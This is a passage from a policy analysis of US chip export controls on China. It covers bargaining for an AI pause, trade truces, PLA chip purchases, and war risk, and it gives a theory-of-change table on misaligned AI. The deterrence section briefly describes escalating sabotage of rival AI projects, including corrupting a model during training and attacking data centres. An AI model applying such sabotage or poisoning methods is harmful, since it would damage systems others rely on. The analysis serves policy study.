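American policy at the end of 2026 follows half of Greenblatt's Plan B. The government is lengthening the lead by restricting access to rented chips, and Congress is considering further controls, but the president opposes giving up any of that lead for safety. Anthropic's six weeks are a small example of Plan C. A law requiring a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use some of the national lead for safety. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay the automation of most office work by at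 most about five months. That is within the measured lead of four to eight months, unless the true figure is at the very bottom of that range.

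## Whether controls help or hinder an agreement with China

A lead of a few months is too short for a pause of several years, so anyone who wants a long pause needs China to join. People who fear war more than misaligned AI also need China's consent to measures such as a ban on autonomous weapons. Both groups may therefore value chip controls as a bargaining tool, even if nobody uses the lead they bring. The controls might push China towards a deal by making its alternatives worse, but they might also convince Beijing that it cannot rely on Washington's promises.

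### An argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, debated this question in early 2026. One of them, alesziegler, argued that President Trump's partial lifting of the controls was good for humanity. The argument was that if superintelligence may be close, countries should pause AI development at once, and because a joint pause requires trust, they should avoid hostile acts, especially in AI. On this view, the controls make sense only for someone who is confident that American superintelligence would turn out well and less confident about China's. The user prefers the American political system but considers such confidence unfounded.

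The post made a second argument, which applies if superintelligence is a long way off. Governments usually reserve heavy trade restrictions for pariah states such as Russia. If China faces them anyway, it has less reason to avoid the behaviour that makes a country a pariah, including military aggression.

Someone who works on export control policy replied that China will not agree to a pause if the United States first gives away its main advantage, but will agree if the alternative is a race it is losing. They compared this to arms control, where countries disarm as part of a treaty, not before signing it. They added that the controls have already done their diplomatic damage, so easing them would give up the advantage without winning back trust. They also disputed the point about pariahs, because ordinary countries often restrict sales of fighter jets, rocket parts and nuclear technology.

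alesziegler accepted the argument about leverage for a world in which the United States was trying to get China to pause. But the Biden administration had no such plan when it imposed the controls, and the Trump administration is even less interested. The United States has plenty of leverage over China anyway, while trust is scarce on both sides, so it makes little sense to spend trust on more leverage. Nor is lost trust gone for good. Chinese and American soldiers fought each other in Korea in the 1950s, yet by 2000 the United States had granted China permanent normal trade relations.

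### The bargain as an inequality

The disagreement fits into one line. Let *q* be the chance, as Beijing sees it, that Washington keeps its word. Let *D* be the value to China of a deal that both sides keep, *B* the value of a deal that Washington breaks, and *R* the value of racing on. China accepts if:

*q·D + (1 − q)·B > R*

Solving for *q* gives the minimum trust China needs, *(R − B) / (D − B)*. If *D* is 10, *B* is 0 and *R* is 6, China accepts only if *q* is above 0.6. Controls that make racing less promising might cut *R* to 4, which lowers the threshold to 0.4. The controls help only if they don't also reduce *q* below the new threshold.

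| Trust before the controls | Trust after the controls | Deal without controls (bar at 0.6) | Deal with controls (bar at 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | No | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | No | No |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Yes | No |

The policy worker has something like the first row in mind. Someone who thinks there is already little trust should expect the second row, where the controls neither produce a deal nor prevent one. The controls seriously hurt the chances of a deal only in the last row, where trust starts high and collapses.

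Verification could also lower the bar. Suppose inspectors could quickly detect that American companies had resumed training, so that a broken deal set China back weeks instead of years. If that raised *B* from 0 to 3, the bar would fall from 0.6 to about 0.43 with *R* still at 6. In this example, verification could lower the bar nearly as much as the controls, with less damage to trust.

The terms of the deal also matter. In a later post, from autumn 2026, alesziegler argued that China is unlikely to accept a permanently inferior position in AI. The official history of the People's Republic treats the century before 1949 as a humiliation caused by technological backwardness. A deal that froze the American lead might therefore be worth only 5 to Beijing, not 10. Even with *R* cut to 4, China would then need a *q* above 0.8, and with *R* at 6 no amount of trust would be enough. A deal that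 set the same ceiling for both countries would be more attractive to China, but the United States would have to stop and let China catch up.

The controls make Washington's own condition for an agreement harder to meet, because the further ahead the United States is, the more it gives up by stopping. If controls raised the value Washington puts on racing from 6 to 8, with the other numbers as before, Washington would need to be 80 percent sure of China's good faith instead of 60 percent. alesziegler suggests that this may be why the superpowers signed nuclear arms treaties only after the Soviet Union had more or less caught up. One exception is the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which the two countries signed while the United States was still far ahead. But that treaty limited testing and did not reduce the American lead in warheads.

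### Rare earths and the truce of 2025

China has leverage too. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider chip curbs, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use these materials, and China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium.

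Beijing took a more damaging step on 4 April 2025, when it began to require export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets. Triolo attributes this to years of American technology controls and expects it to constrain American action against China for a decade. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* calls it a response to tariffs, which fits the timing better, as Trump had announced sweeping tariffs two days earlier. Both explanations are probably right. Triolo dates the preparation of the licensing system to 2022, so the controls may have led Beijing to build the system that it later used to respond to the tariffs.

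Trust was also declining. Soon after trade talks in Geneva in May 2025, the US Commerce Department declared that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls. Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025) reports that Beijing accused Washington of undermining what the two sides had just agreed. The department softened its wording to a warning about risks, but this did not satisfy Beijing. *q* depends on what Beijing thinks it was promised, even if an American official could answer that Geneva was about trade and that nobody had promised to leave chips alone.

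That autumn the United States did suspend an export control in exchange for a Chinese concession. In late September it had extended its technology restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, and on 9 October China greatly expanded its rare-earth licensing requirements. Three weeks later Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea. China suspended its new rare-earth controls and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries, each for a year, according to the Greek news site Euro2day (2025). Washington also halved a tariff linked to fentanyl, to 10 percent. The question of Nvidia's chips remained open, according to Macao News' *Xi-Trump summit yields results in South Korea*.

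Bargaining over export controls can work, but in Busan the United States used it to get minerals. Neither side made concessions on AI development, and the other easings of 2025 brought none either. Lutnick had linked H20 sales to a deal on magnets, and the H200 decision was meant to bring in revenue. A Council on Foreign Relations briefing said officials treated such sales more as commercial transactions than as national security matters.

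The prospect of a trade deal probably held back new controls as well. In July 2025 the White House had asked for restrictions on the components of chipmaking machines. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), the researcher Winter-Levy said at an event at the think tank CNAS that he wasn't sure when the restrictions would come, because export controls might be up for negotiation in the trade talks.

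The easings also test alesziegler's claim that lifting controls rebuilds trust. Beijing responded to both easings by discouraging its companies from buying the chips, so any gain in trust was too small to overcome its fear of depending on the chips. The policy worker's claim that Washington has already suffered the consequences of the controls is true only of the old ones. China has retaliated, or threatened to, when the rules became stricter, which suggests that each new restriction brings new consequences.

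### Beijing's answer to Amodei

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay brought the policy worker's argument to a much larger audience. He wanted the United States to keep chips from China and widen its lead, but wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). An editorial in the state-run Global Times described the plan as strangling China's development first and negotiating a slowdown afterwards, as reported in ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026). This summary is hostile, but it describes the leverage strategy fairly accurately. The editorial added that excluding China would raise the risk of losing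 control of AI.

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, saw a contradiction in asking China to cooperate while trying to slow it down. Under the inequality, the two need not conflict, because the strategy is supposed to produce cooperation by lowering *R*. Xiang's complaint is still evidence that the same policy lowers *q*. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai said that if Washington wants cooperation on AI, China would like it to remove export controls and take Chinese companies off its restricted lists. He added that trust has to come before any dialogue on sensitive technical matters, according to a syndicated report carried by NDTV.

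State media and scholars are an imperfect guide to what Xi would accept in private, because a government that planned to bargain hard would denounce the controls even if they were making it more willing to deal. Xi's behaviour later that month is better evidence.

### The hotline and the Shenzhen meeting

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, which include a $30 billion reciprocal tariff reduction and an extension of the trade truce. The governments also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Chip controls do not appear on the list, so the two governments reached the AI agreement without the United States offering to relax the controls.

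InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site, reported that the channel had no starting date and that the governments had not said which incidents would justify using it or what they would share. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

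The hotline shows that chip controls don't rule out cooperation on AI, but it is weak evidence about a pause. If China joins a hotline and the Americans never call, China loses almost nothing, so *B* is nearly equal to *R* in the inequality and very little trust is enough. But a country that stops training its best models while its rival secretly continues could lose a great deal.

Trump also made clear that he did not want a pause. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He put the American lead at one to two years, well above the measured four to eight months. CBS News quoted him explaining his reluctance to cooperate: "When you're leading, you don't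 open it up to each other." Alesziegler predicted this effect, in which a larger lead makes Washington less willing to deal.

The next meeting was held in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule against renting chips abroad took effect. Two days earlier, China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the leaders' consensus, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Yet neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned AI chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control. As far as either government has disclosed, the US did not trade away any chip controls in Shenzhen.

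Five days later Beijing extended its suspension of the minerals ban, but only until 27 January 2027. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University, quoted in Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, said that China was keeping the chip dispute apart from the truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch". This separation suggests that one new rule would not end all cooperation, but it also weakens the case for using chips as leverage, because that strategy needs Beijing to connect them with a deal on AI.

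### A demand and an offer

Pressure gives a country leverage only if the other side knows what would end the pressure and believes that it would end. China's new rare-earth controls met both conditions in 2025. China wanted lower tariffs and the suspension of the rule on subsidiaries, and it suspended the controls when it got them. But rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier level in November 2026, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), so Washington has its own reasons to doubt Beijing's word.

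The United States has made clear demands about soybeans, fentanyl and magnets, but it has not publicly named any step on AI that China could take to get the chip controls lifted. A Chinese official considering an offer to limit the size of training runs, for example, could not tell from American statements whether China would get any more chips in return.

The United States also has no credible offer to make in return for Chinese concessions on AI safety. If the purpose of the controls is the largest possible lead, as Jake Sullivan said in 2022, then no such concession would justify lifting them. Trump, by contrast, suggested in a television interview in the week of the Shenzhen meeting that the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA. If the chips' age is the only condition for selling them,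 Beijing has little reason to make concessions for chips it can get by waiting.

Chinese officials can also doubt whether Trump could deliver on an agreement. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and bills to restrict chip sales by law are advancing. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, has said that different American agencies have "different practices", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times. Within about a week in November, one part of the government introduced the administration's toughest chip rule and the president lobbied Nvidia to reinstate Jensen Huang, a leading opponent of such rules, as chief executive. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November.

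Congress could supply both conditions. A law could state which verified limits on AI development would lead to which relaxation of the controls, and a promise in a statute would be harder for the next president to withdraw. Rented computing power would probably be the safest thing to offer, because an American cloud company can cut off a customer on the day a deal collapses. Rhodium Group's transactional scenario includes such rentals, but as part of a broader bargain with Beijing rather than in return for limits on AI.

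Small steps would also narrow the disagreement between Jiang, who wants trust first, and the policy worker, who doesn't want to give up anything before a treaty. If each side could withdraw from a step after a few months without losing much, neither would need much trust to take it. The minerals truce already works this way, with suspensions that last from two months to a year.

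## Military denial and the risk of war

Officials who expect no agreement with China can still defend the chip controls on military grounds, but they tend to conflate the claim that the controls weaken China's armed forces with the claim that they make war between the great powers less likely. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a country that expects to grow weaker may decide to fight sooner.

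### From the chip to the battlefield

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want AI for a wide range of tasks. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. Units wanted to detect American ships and submarines, control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and produce deepfakes. They also asked for software that advises commanders, partly because the PLA doubts the skill of its officers. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments more than finished weapons. The data leave out classified purchases, and nobody outside the PLA knows how many of the requests produced working systems.

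Only some of these uses depend on advanced chips. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, an analysis for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Bresnick (2026) lists language models, decision support and the merging of data from many sensors as uses that do. Computer vision, which lets a drone recognise a tank, can often run on weaker hardware. He concludes that stricter controls would hurt the PLA but would not cripple all of its AI plans.

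Even demanding military uses seldom need a cluster as large as those used to train frontier models, as Chinese military buyers' attempted purchases show.

### Nvidia chips and Chinese military buyers

WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the largest search for such purchases, covered more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of the records named a specific chip model. Nvidia's A100 appeared in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The buyers came from every major branch of the PLA.

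The A100 came under the controls only in October 2022, so some of the 177 records may predate the ban. Thubron also points out in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* that a record can show that a unit wanted a chip without showing that it got one. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen study, nevertheless considers it irrefutable that American technology is equipping the Chinese military.

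Smaller searches in 2026 found the same pattern among universities and contractors:

- C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. Not all the buyers had close military ties.
- The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) compared Nvidia's list of more than 120 Chinese partner firms with procurement records. At least 23 had won bids since 2022 to supply buyers that the United States has blacklisted for military links. The average contract was worth about $250,000, and not every deal included Nvidia products.
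- In November, Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. According to Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on missiles and military aircraft, had bought two H200s in October for about $123,000. It had also rented access to more powerful servers under five contracts.

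McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes hundreds of PLA requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Its examples, and those from WireScreen and Reuters, show that much military work needs only a few chips.

| Buyer | Hardware sought or rented | Use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA research laboratory, 2025 | 16 H100s | Modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics | McFaul and Bresnick |
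| Cyberspace Force unit, 2024 | Servers with A100-class chips | Password cracking | WireScreen |
| Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school, 2026 | Two rentals of eight H200s | Adapting existing AI models | Reuters |
| Another institute at the same university, 2026 | At least 24 A100s | Simulating structures and fluid flow | Reuters |

Nvidia replies that a few dozen second-hand chips would not power advanced military AI. That is too few to train a frontier model, but the buyers in the table wanted the chips for other work. Such work is hard to stop with export controls, because smugglers can easily move a few dozen chips.

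### Why the military goes short last

The largest contract WireScreen found was a roughly $55 million contract for a cluster of 474 servers at the National University of Defense Technology. If each server held eight chips, the cluster would have about 3,800 chips. Even if every chip were as fast as an H100, the cluster would account for less than 0.1 percent of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress estimates China has.

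If the military needs 1 percent of China's compute and the controls cut the national total in half, the military would then need 2 percent. Beijing could pay more than commercial customers or order a state-owned company to hand over its chips. The shortage would fall on the companies that train and run civilian models. Nvidia told The Wire China that the country's millions of domestic chips are "more than enough for every military use". Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but this arithmetic supports its claim.

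Soon after the October 2022 rule, the industry analyst Jay Goldberg predicted in *US-China Chip War with the Chip Avengers*, a discussion hosted by Schneider, that the PLA would get its chips on the open market through dozens of shell companies. WireScreen has since counted 374 suppliers, some with a single employee. Military buyers also rent computing time. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force signed a deal worth about $2.8 million with a commercial provider, so there was no shipment to the military to intercept.

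But military priority has limits. WireScreen also found failed tenders, shortages and higher costs. A missile programme that the leadership cares about probably has a special claim on scarce chips, but a small unit advertising for two servers does not. Controls aimed at the PLA's own purchases therefore seem to slow its experiments more than its most important projects.

### How civilian models reach the PLA

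Limits on the whole country's compute can still affect the military through the models it takes from civilian companies. McFaul and Bresnick believe that China's best models come from commercial laboratories, not the government. If those laboratories have fewer chips, they build weaker models or build them later, and the PLA has to wait too.

Moving a civilian model into military use takes little effort. DeepSeek trains a model on Nvidia chips and publishes the weights. A contractor then adapts the model to a military task and installs it on the PLA's own servers. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement requests within six months for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest winners, 100 Trust, builds its systems mainly on Huawei processors. The PLA can thus run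 a model without any American hardware, even when the model's training depends on it.

According to McFaul and Bresnick, one unit requested a DeepSeek model to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other units wanted one to command groups of unmanned vehicles, or to practise "intelligent attack" on a simulated computer network.

This is a better military argument for broad controls than the smuggling cases, because Beijing would have to give a laboratory enough chips to train a frontier model, and moving a few thousand from civilian to military use wouldn't be enough. But the effect on the PLA can hardly exceed the effect on Chinese AI as a whole, which even watertight controls would delay by only about five to 10 months. The PLA can also download open models from other countries if Chinese ones fall behind.

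Slow adoption by the American military could easily cancel out a delay of that size. Suppose American models are seven months ahead, the American military takes 24 months to put a new one into service, and the PLA takes 12. The PLA would have its version in use after 19 months, five months before the Americans. These times are invented, but Probasco and colleagues warn that better models don't guarantee faster military adoption. Bresnick therefore treats the controls as a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time, which it must use to protect its forces against Chinese surveillance and to adopt AI itself.

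The PLA has problems besides chips. Cheung and Lau describe Chinese military researchers who complained of unreliable response times and tests too small to trust. Some had seen a DeepSeek model assign targets too aggressively. More compute might help with some of these problems, but the PLA would still have to test the systems and train officers to use them.

The controls therefore probably slow the PLA's use of the most capable models somewhat, and do much less to hold back its drones, missiles and simulations. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports a congressional commission's finding that China's military is seeking Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons. That finding shows that the PLA wants better chips, but not how much worse it would fight without them.

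### Deterrence and the balance of power

Weakening China's armed forces should make war less likely if it convinces Beijing that China would lose. Beijing therefore has to see that it is weaker. It can count aircraft carriers from satellite images, but it can't easily tell how much an American AI system would help in a battle that nobody has fought.

Even a visible and enormous technological lead does not deter every hostile act. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons in June 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The American monopoly did not prevent the blockade, though it may have kept Stalin from going further. An AI lead might similarly deter an invasion of Taiwan but not a blockade.

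Controls could also postpone the moment when China overtakes the United States. Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958, holds that great-power war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger becomes about as powerful as the leading country. Graham Allison of Harvard later counted 16 cases in five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 ended in war. Both cases since 1945 ended peacefully, however, possibly because of nuclear weapons. Allison's critics dispute which cases belong on the list.

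If the theory is right, delaying the crossover is useful mainly when the countries will be better able to manage it later. The delay may also be short, because national power depends on the economy, the navy and much else. Holding back Chinese AI by less than a year would barely change the date of the crossover unless AI came to matter more than all the rest. If it did, the crossover might never happen, and Chinese leaders would have a different reason to worry.

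### A closing window

A country that expects its rival to become unbeatable may attack while it still has a chance of winning. German generals in 1914 feared that rearmament would make Russia too strong to fight by about 1917, and many historians think this fear made them more willing to go to war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage, because a rival with superintelligence could dominate them and a rival that lost control of it could destroy them. It predicts that each country will therefore threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects, and calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

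Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that starts with spying and continues with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants come next, then physical attacks, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, because a government that expects it has less reason to try for a monopoly. They recommend agreeing on what each step means, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

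They want chip controls mainly to keep AI chips from terrorists and small pariah states. But if they are right about superpowers, controls that gave the United States an overwhelming lead over China would also give China a reason to attack American data centres. A lead of a few months might not give China that reason, unless AI research was accelerating so fast that a few months looked decisive.

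History offers only partial support for MAIM. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, but didn't go ahead. An attack on data centres in Texas would be far riskier for Beijing than any of these operations.

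It's also hard to say when China would act. AI improves with every training run, often inside companies that keep their best models secret, so there is no single event like a nuclear test to respond to. China could sabotage a harmless project or miss the dangerous one. Covert sabotage also takes hacking skill, which increasingly depends on AI. If the controls left China far behind in AI, its covert sabotage might fail, leaving it with only violent forms.

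AI could also lead to war by mistake. Probasco and colleagues warn that commanders who rely too heavily on AI advice may misjudge a crisis. Export controls reduce this danger for a while if they delay the PLA's use of AI advisory systems, but increase it if the PLA uses such systems anyway with less reliable models.

### Taiwan's factories

Taiwan is the most likely place for a war between the United States and China, and its factories make most of the chips that the controls keep from Chinese buyers. Some people call the chip industry Taiwan's "silicon shield", because China would hesitate to start a war that could destroy factories it relies on. The controls weaken that shield by cutting Chinese AI companies off from TSMC's most advanced production. Some of it remains because Chinese manufacturers still need less advanced Taiwanese chips for products such as cars and phones.

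The controls also mean that a halt in Taiwan's chip production would hurt the United States more than China. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's chips made in 2026 to supply about 26 times as much compute as Huawei's. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, while Huawei now relies mainly on factories in China. A war or blockade that stopped Taiwanese production would eliminate most of the American advantage in new chips. American companies would keep the chips they already had, and factories elsewhere could replace some of the lost production. But a Chinese leader who thought AI would decide the balance of power could see a benefit in closing Taiwan's factories, even without capturing them.

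There is no public sign that Beijing thinks this way. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), as summarised by Jiji Press, attributes the danger to politics. The commission expects China to put pressure on Taiwan's voters in the 2026 local elections and the 2028 presidential election, and then judge whether it can achieve unification by political means. If China decides it can't, it may restrict shipping or impose a blockade. The commission thinks the next 24 months could shape relations for years. Chips are unlikely to be the reason for a blockade, though they might affect how much it would harm China.

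### Trade expectations and the oil embargo of 1941

Trade can discourage war because both sides would lose that trade if they fought. Reducing the chip trade gives both countries less to lose, but only slightly. Jensen Huang estimated the Chinese market for Nvidia's chips at $50 billion a year, while the United States and China traded about $580 billion in goods in 2024.

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that leaders' expectations about future trade affect the risk of war more than the current level of trade does. In his trade-expectations theory, a country that depends heavily on imports stays peaceful if it expects to keep getting them, but if it expects to lose them, its dependence gives it a reason to fight before it grows weaker.

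Japan in 1941 is the standard example. It imported roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States and was already fighting a long war in China. Washington had restricted aviation fuel and scrap metal in 1940. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, which meant it needed licences to pay for American goods. Some historians think he meant to let some oil through, but the officials in charge refused to release the money. Japan's navy had enough oil for about two years, or less in a war. Washington wanted Japan to leave China, but Japan's leaders would not accept this. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to capture the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

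The chip controls are similar in several ways. In both cases, the United States controlled something that a rival considered essential to its future strength, it tightened the restrictions in stages, and officials could turn a licence requirement into an embargo by refusing applications. China also has no clear way to get the controls lifted.

But the differences are large:

- A ship burns its oil, while a chip works for years. Japan's navy would have stopped moving, but China's data centres will keep running without new deliveries and gradually fall behind.
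- Japan could not produce nearly enough oil of its own. China makes more AI chips each year, so waiting may improve its position.
- Japan could pump oil from captured fields. China could not run TSMC's factories for long without machines, parts and materials from countries that would probably stop supplying them.
- The freeze of 1941 ended almost all trade between the two countries, whereas the chip controls affect a small part of it.
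- Japan's enemies had no nuclear weapons.

Beijing has also turned away most of the H200s that Washington approved, whereas no Japanese government in 1941 would have refused American oil. China's leaders evidently think building their own chip industry is worth some delay in AI, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that they must get foreign chips or go to war.

The analogy would be closer if Beijing decided that AI was about to determine the balance of power and that its own chips would arrive too late. Its expectations about future access to US chips would then matter a great deal. On Copeland's theory, two policies that withhold the same chips today can carry different risks of war if they lead Beijing to expect different access later. Trump's suggestion that China might eventually get Blackwell chips gives Beijing some reason to wait, whereas Jake Sullivan's aim of the largest possible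 lead does not.

### What has changed since 2022

A week after the first controls, poppinfresh (2022), in *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how they would affect the risk of conflict. poppinfresh noted that the evidence on whether trade promotes peace is surprisingly mixed. Separating the US and Chinese economies might make war more likely by making a break in supplies less damaging, while delaying a dangerous power transition might make it less likely, and poppinfresh could not tell which effect was larger. A commenter, aogara, was sure that the controls increased the chance of war, because he thought they were designed to prepare for one.

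The absence of war since then is very weak evidence about how the controls affected the risk of one. If they had doubled the yearly risk from 1 to 2 percent, the chance of four years without a war would have fallen only from 96 to 92 percent.

China's behaviour is slightly more informative. It responded to the controls with restrictions on minerals and support for its own chipmakers, but still agreed to truces and summits. This is some evidence against the fear that losing access to chips would push it towards war. But it doesn't show what Beijing would do if American AI threatened to become unbeatable, because that situation hasn't arisen yet. The 2022 conclusion that the net effect is unclear, even in its direction, therefore still holds.

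### When weakening China makes it more dangerous

A simple calculation shows how a control can succeed militarily and still make war more likely. Suppose Beijing compares a war over Taiwan now with one in five years. It fights now if waiting would lower its chance of winning by more than the war would cost:

*chance of winning now − chance of winning later > cost of war*

The cost of war is expressed as a percentage of the value China places on Taiwan. A cost of 25 points means that China would give up a quarter of that value to avoid the war. The figures are invented.

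| Scenario | Chance now | Chance in five years | War now if it costs 25 points? | War now if it costs 15 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 40 percent | 50 percent | No | No |
| Mild controls | 40 percent | 35 percent | No | No |
| Severe controls | 40 percent | 20 percent | No | Yes |
| Decisive American AI | 40 percent | 5 percent | Yes | Yes |

Someone who cares only about winning a war in five years would prefer the last row, while someone who wants to avoid a war would prefer one of the first two. In the third row, peace depends on what else China would lose by fighting. If the controls and the wider trade conflict reduce that loss from 25 points to 15, China would choose war.

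China acts on what it believes, so exaggerated claims of American progress can be as dangerous as real progress. When Trump overstates the American lead, he may make China more pessimistic about its future chances without improving American defences.

The United States can reduce the danger by making an early attack less promising. If better defences in Taiwan cut China's chance of winning a war now from 40 to 25 percent, severe controls would no longer lead to war at either cost, because waiting would lower that chance by only five points. Even in the last row, war would then make sense for China only at the lower cost. The Trump administration has been doing the opposite, tightening the controls on rented chips while postponing arms sales to Taiwan. The commission warns that this delay is weakening the island's ability to deter an attack.

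## How to write down and test a theory of change

Judging whether the controls work requires first stating what they are for, because the same control can both weaken China's armed forces and make war more likely. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, written soon after the October 2023 rules, called the idea that the United States and its allies can significantly slow Chinese chipmaking "a hypothesis—nothing more". Supporters can make it testable by stating in advance which results would prove them wrong.

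The two theories of change below do this for misalignment and for conflict. The thresholds are suggestions that no official has adopted. Anyone who finds one too strict can change it, but only before the results are known.

### A theory of change for misalignment

The final goal is a lower chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. The controls are supposed to help by giving American developers time.

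| Link | Assumption | Indicator | Data source | Result that counts as failure | What policy should then do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The controls hold | Smuggling, rentals and Chinese-made chips don't replace what the rules withhold | Chinese compute as a percentage of American compute | Sellers' accounts, export records, surveys of data centres | In November 2027 the percentage is no lower than forecasters expected without the rental rule | Move enforcement to the source that grew most. If that is Chinese production, tighten controls on memory and tools |
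| They yield a lead | Chinese developers need compute and can't cheaply copy American models | Months by which Chinese models trail on unpublished tests, averaged over a year | CAISI, the government's testing body | The compute gap doubles, but the lag grows by less than two months | Deal with distillation and theft before restricting more chips |
| The lead lasts long enough | Dangerous AI arrives before China's chip industry matures | Forecast dates for both events | Recorded forecasts, counts of Chinese chips with Chinese memory | At two yearly reviews in a row, forecasters expect the chip industry to mature first | Loosen controls on finished chips and keep those on tools |
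| Someone spends the lead on safety | Companies slow down together, or a law makes them | Weeks of delay that outsiders have confirmed | Evaluators placed inside the companies | By the end of 2027 there is no binding waiting period and no confirmed delay longer than a month | Pass a waiting period before tightening further, or stop citing safety as a reason for the controls |
| The time helps | Months of work make a real difference to alignment | Share of known faults that developers fix, checked with tests the model can't recognise | Independent testers | After three months of delay, testers are no more confident that the model is safe | Seek a verified joint halt instead of a longer lead |

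The two-month threshold comes from the formula used earlier. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, halving China's compute should add 3.6 months to the lead. A gain of less than two months would mean that Chinese developers had made up for more than about 44% of the loss.

### The chance that every link holds

Estimating the probability that each link holds shows where improvement would matter most. The probabilities below are invented, and each is conditional on all earlier links holding.

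| Link | Chance that it holds | Chance that the chain has held so far | Result for the whole chain if this chance rises by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controls hold | 0.8 | 80 percent | 6.8 percent |
| They yield a lead | 0.7 | 56 percent | 6.9 percent |
| The lead lasts long enough | 0.6 | 34 percent | 7.1 percent |
| Someone spends it on safety | 0.3 | 10 percent | 8.1 percent |
| The time helps | 0.6 | 6 percent | 7.1 percent |

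The whole chain has about a 6 percent chance of holding. Perfect enforcement would raise the probability of the enforcement step from 0.8 to 1, which would raise the chance for the whole chain by a quarter, to 7.6 percent. Doubling the chance that someone uses the lead would double it, to 12 percent, although most of the argument in Washington is about enforcement.

Raising the chance *p* of one step by *d* multiplies the overall result by 1 + *d/p*, so ten extra percentage points help most at the least likely step. That step may also be the hardest to improve. A few dozen more inspectors might improve enforcement noticeably, while a law that slows down American companies needs a president who will sign it.

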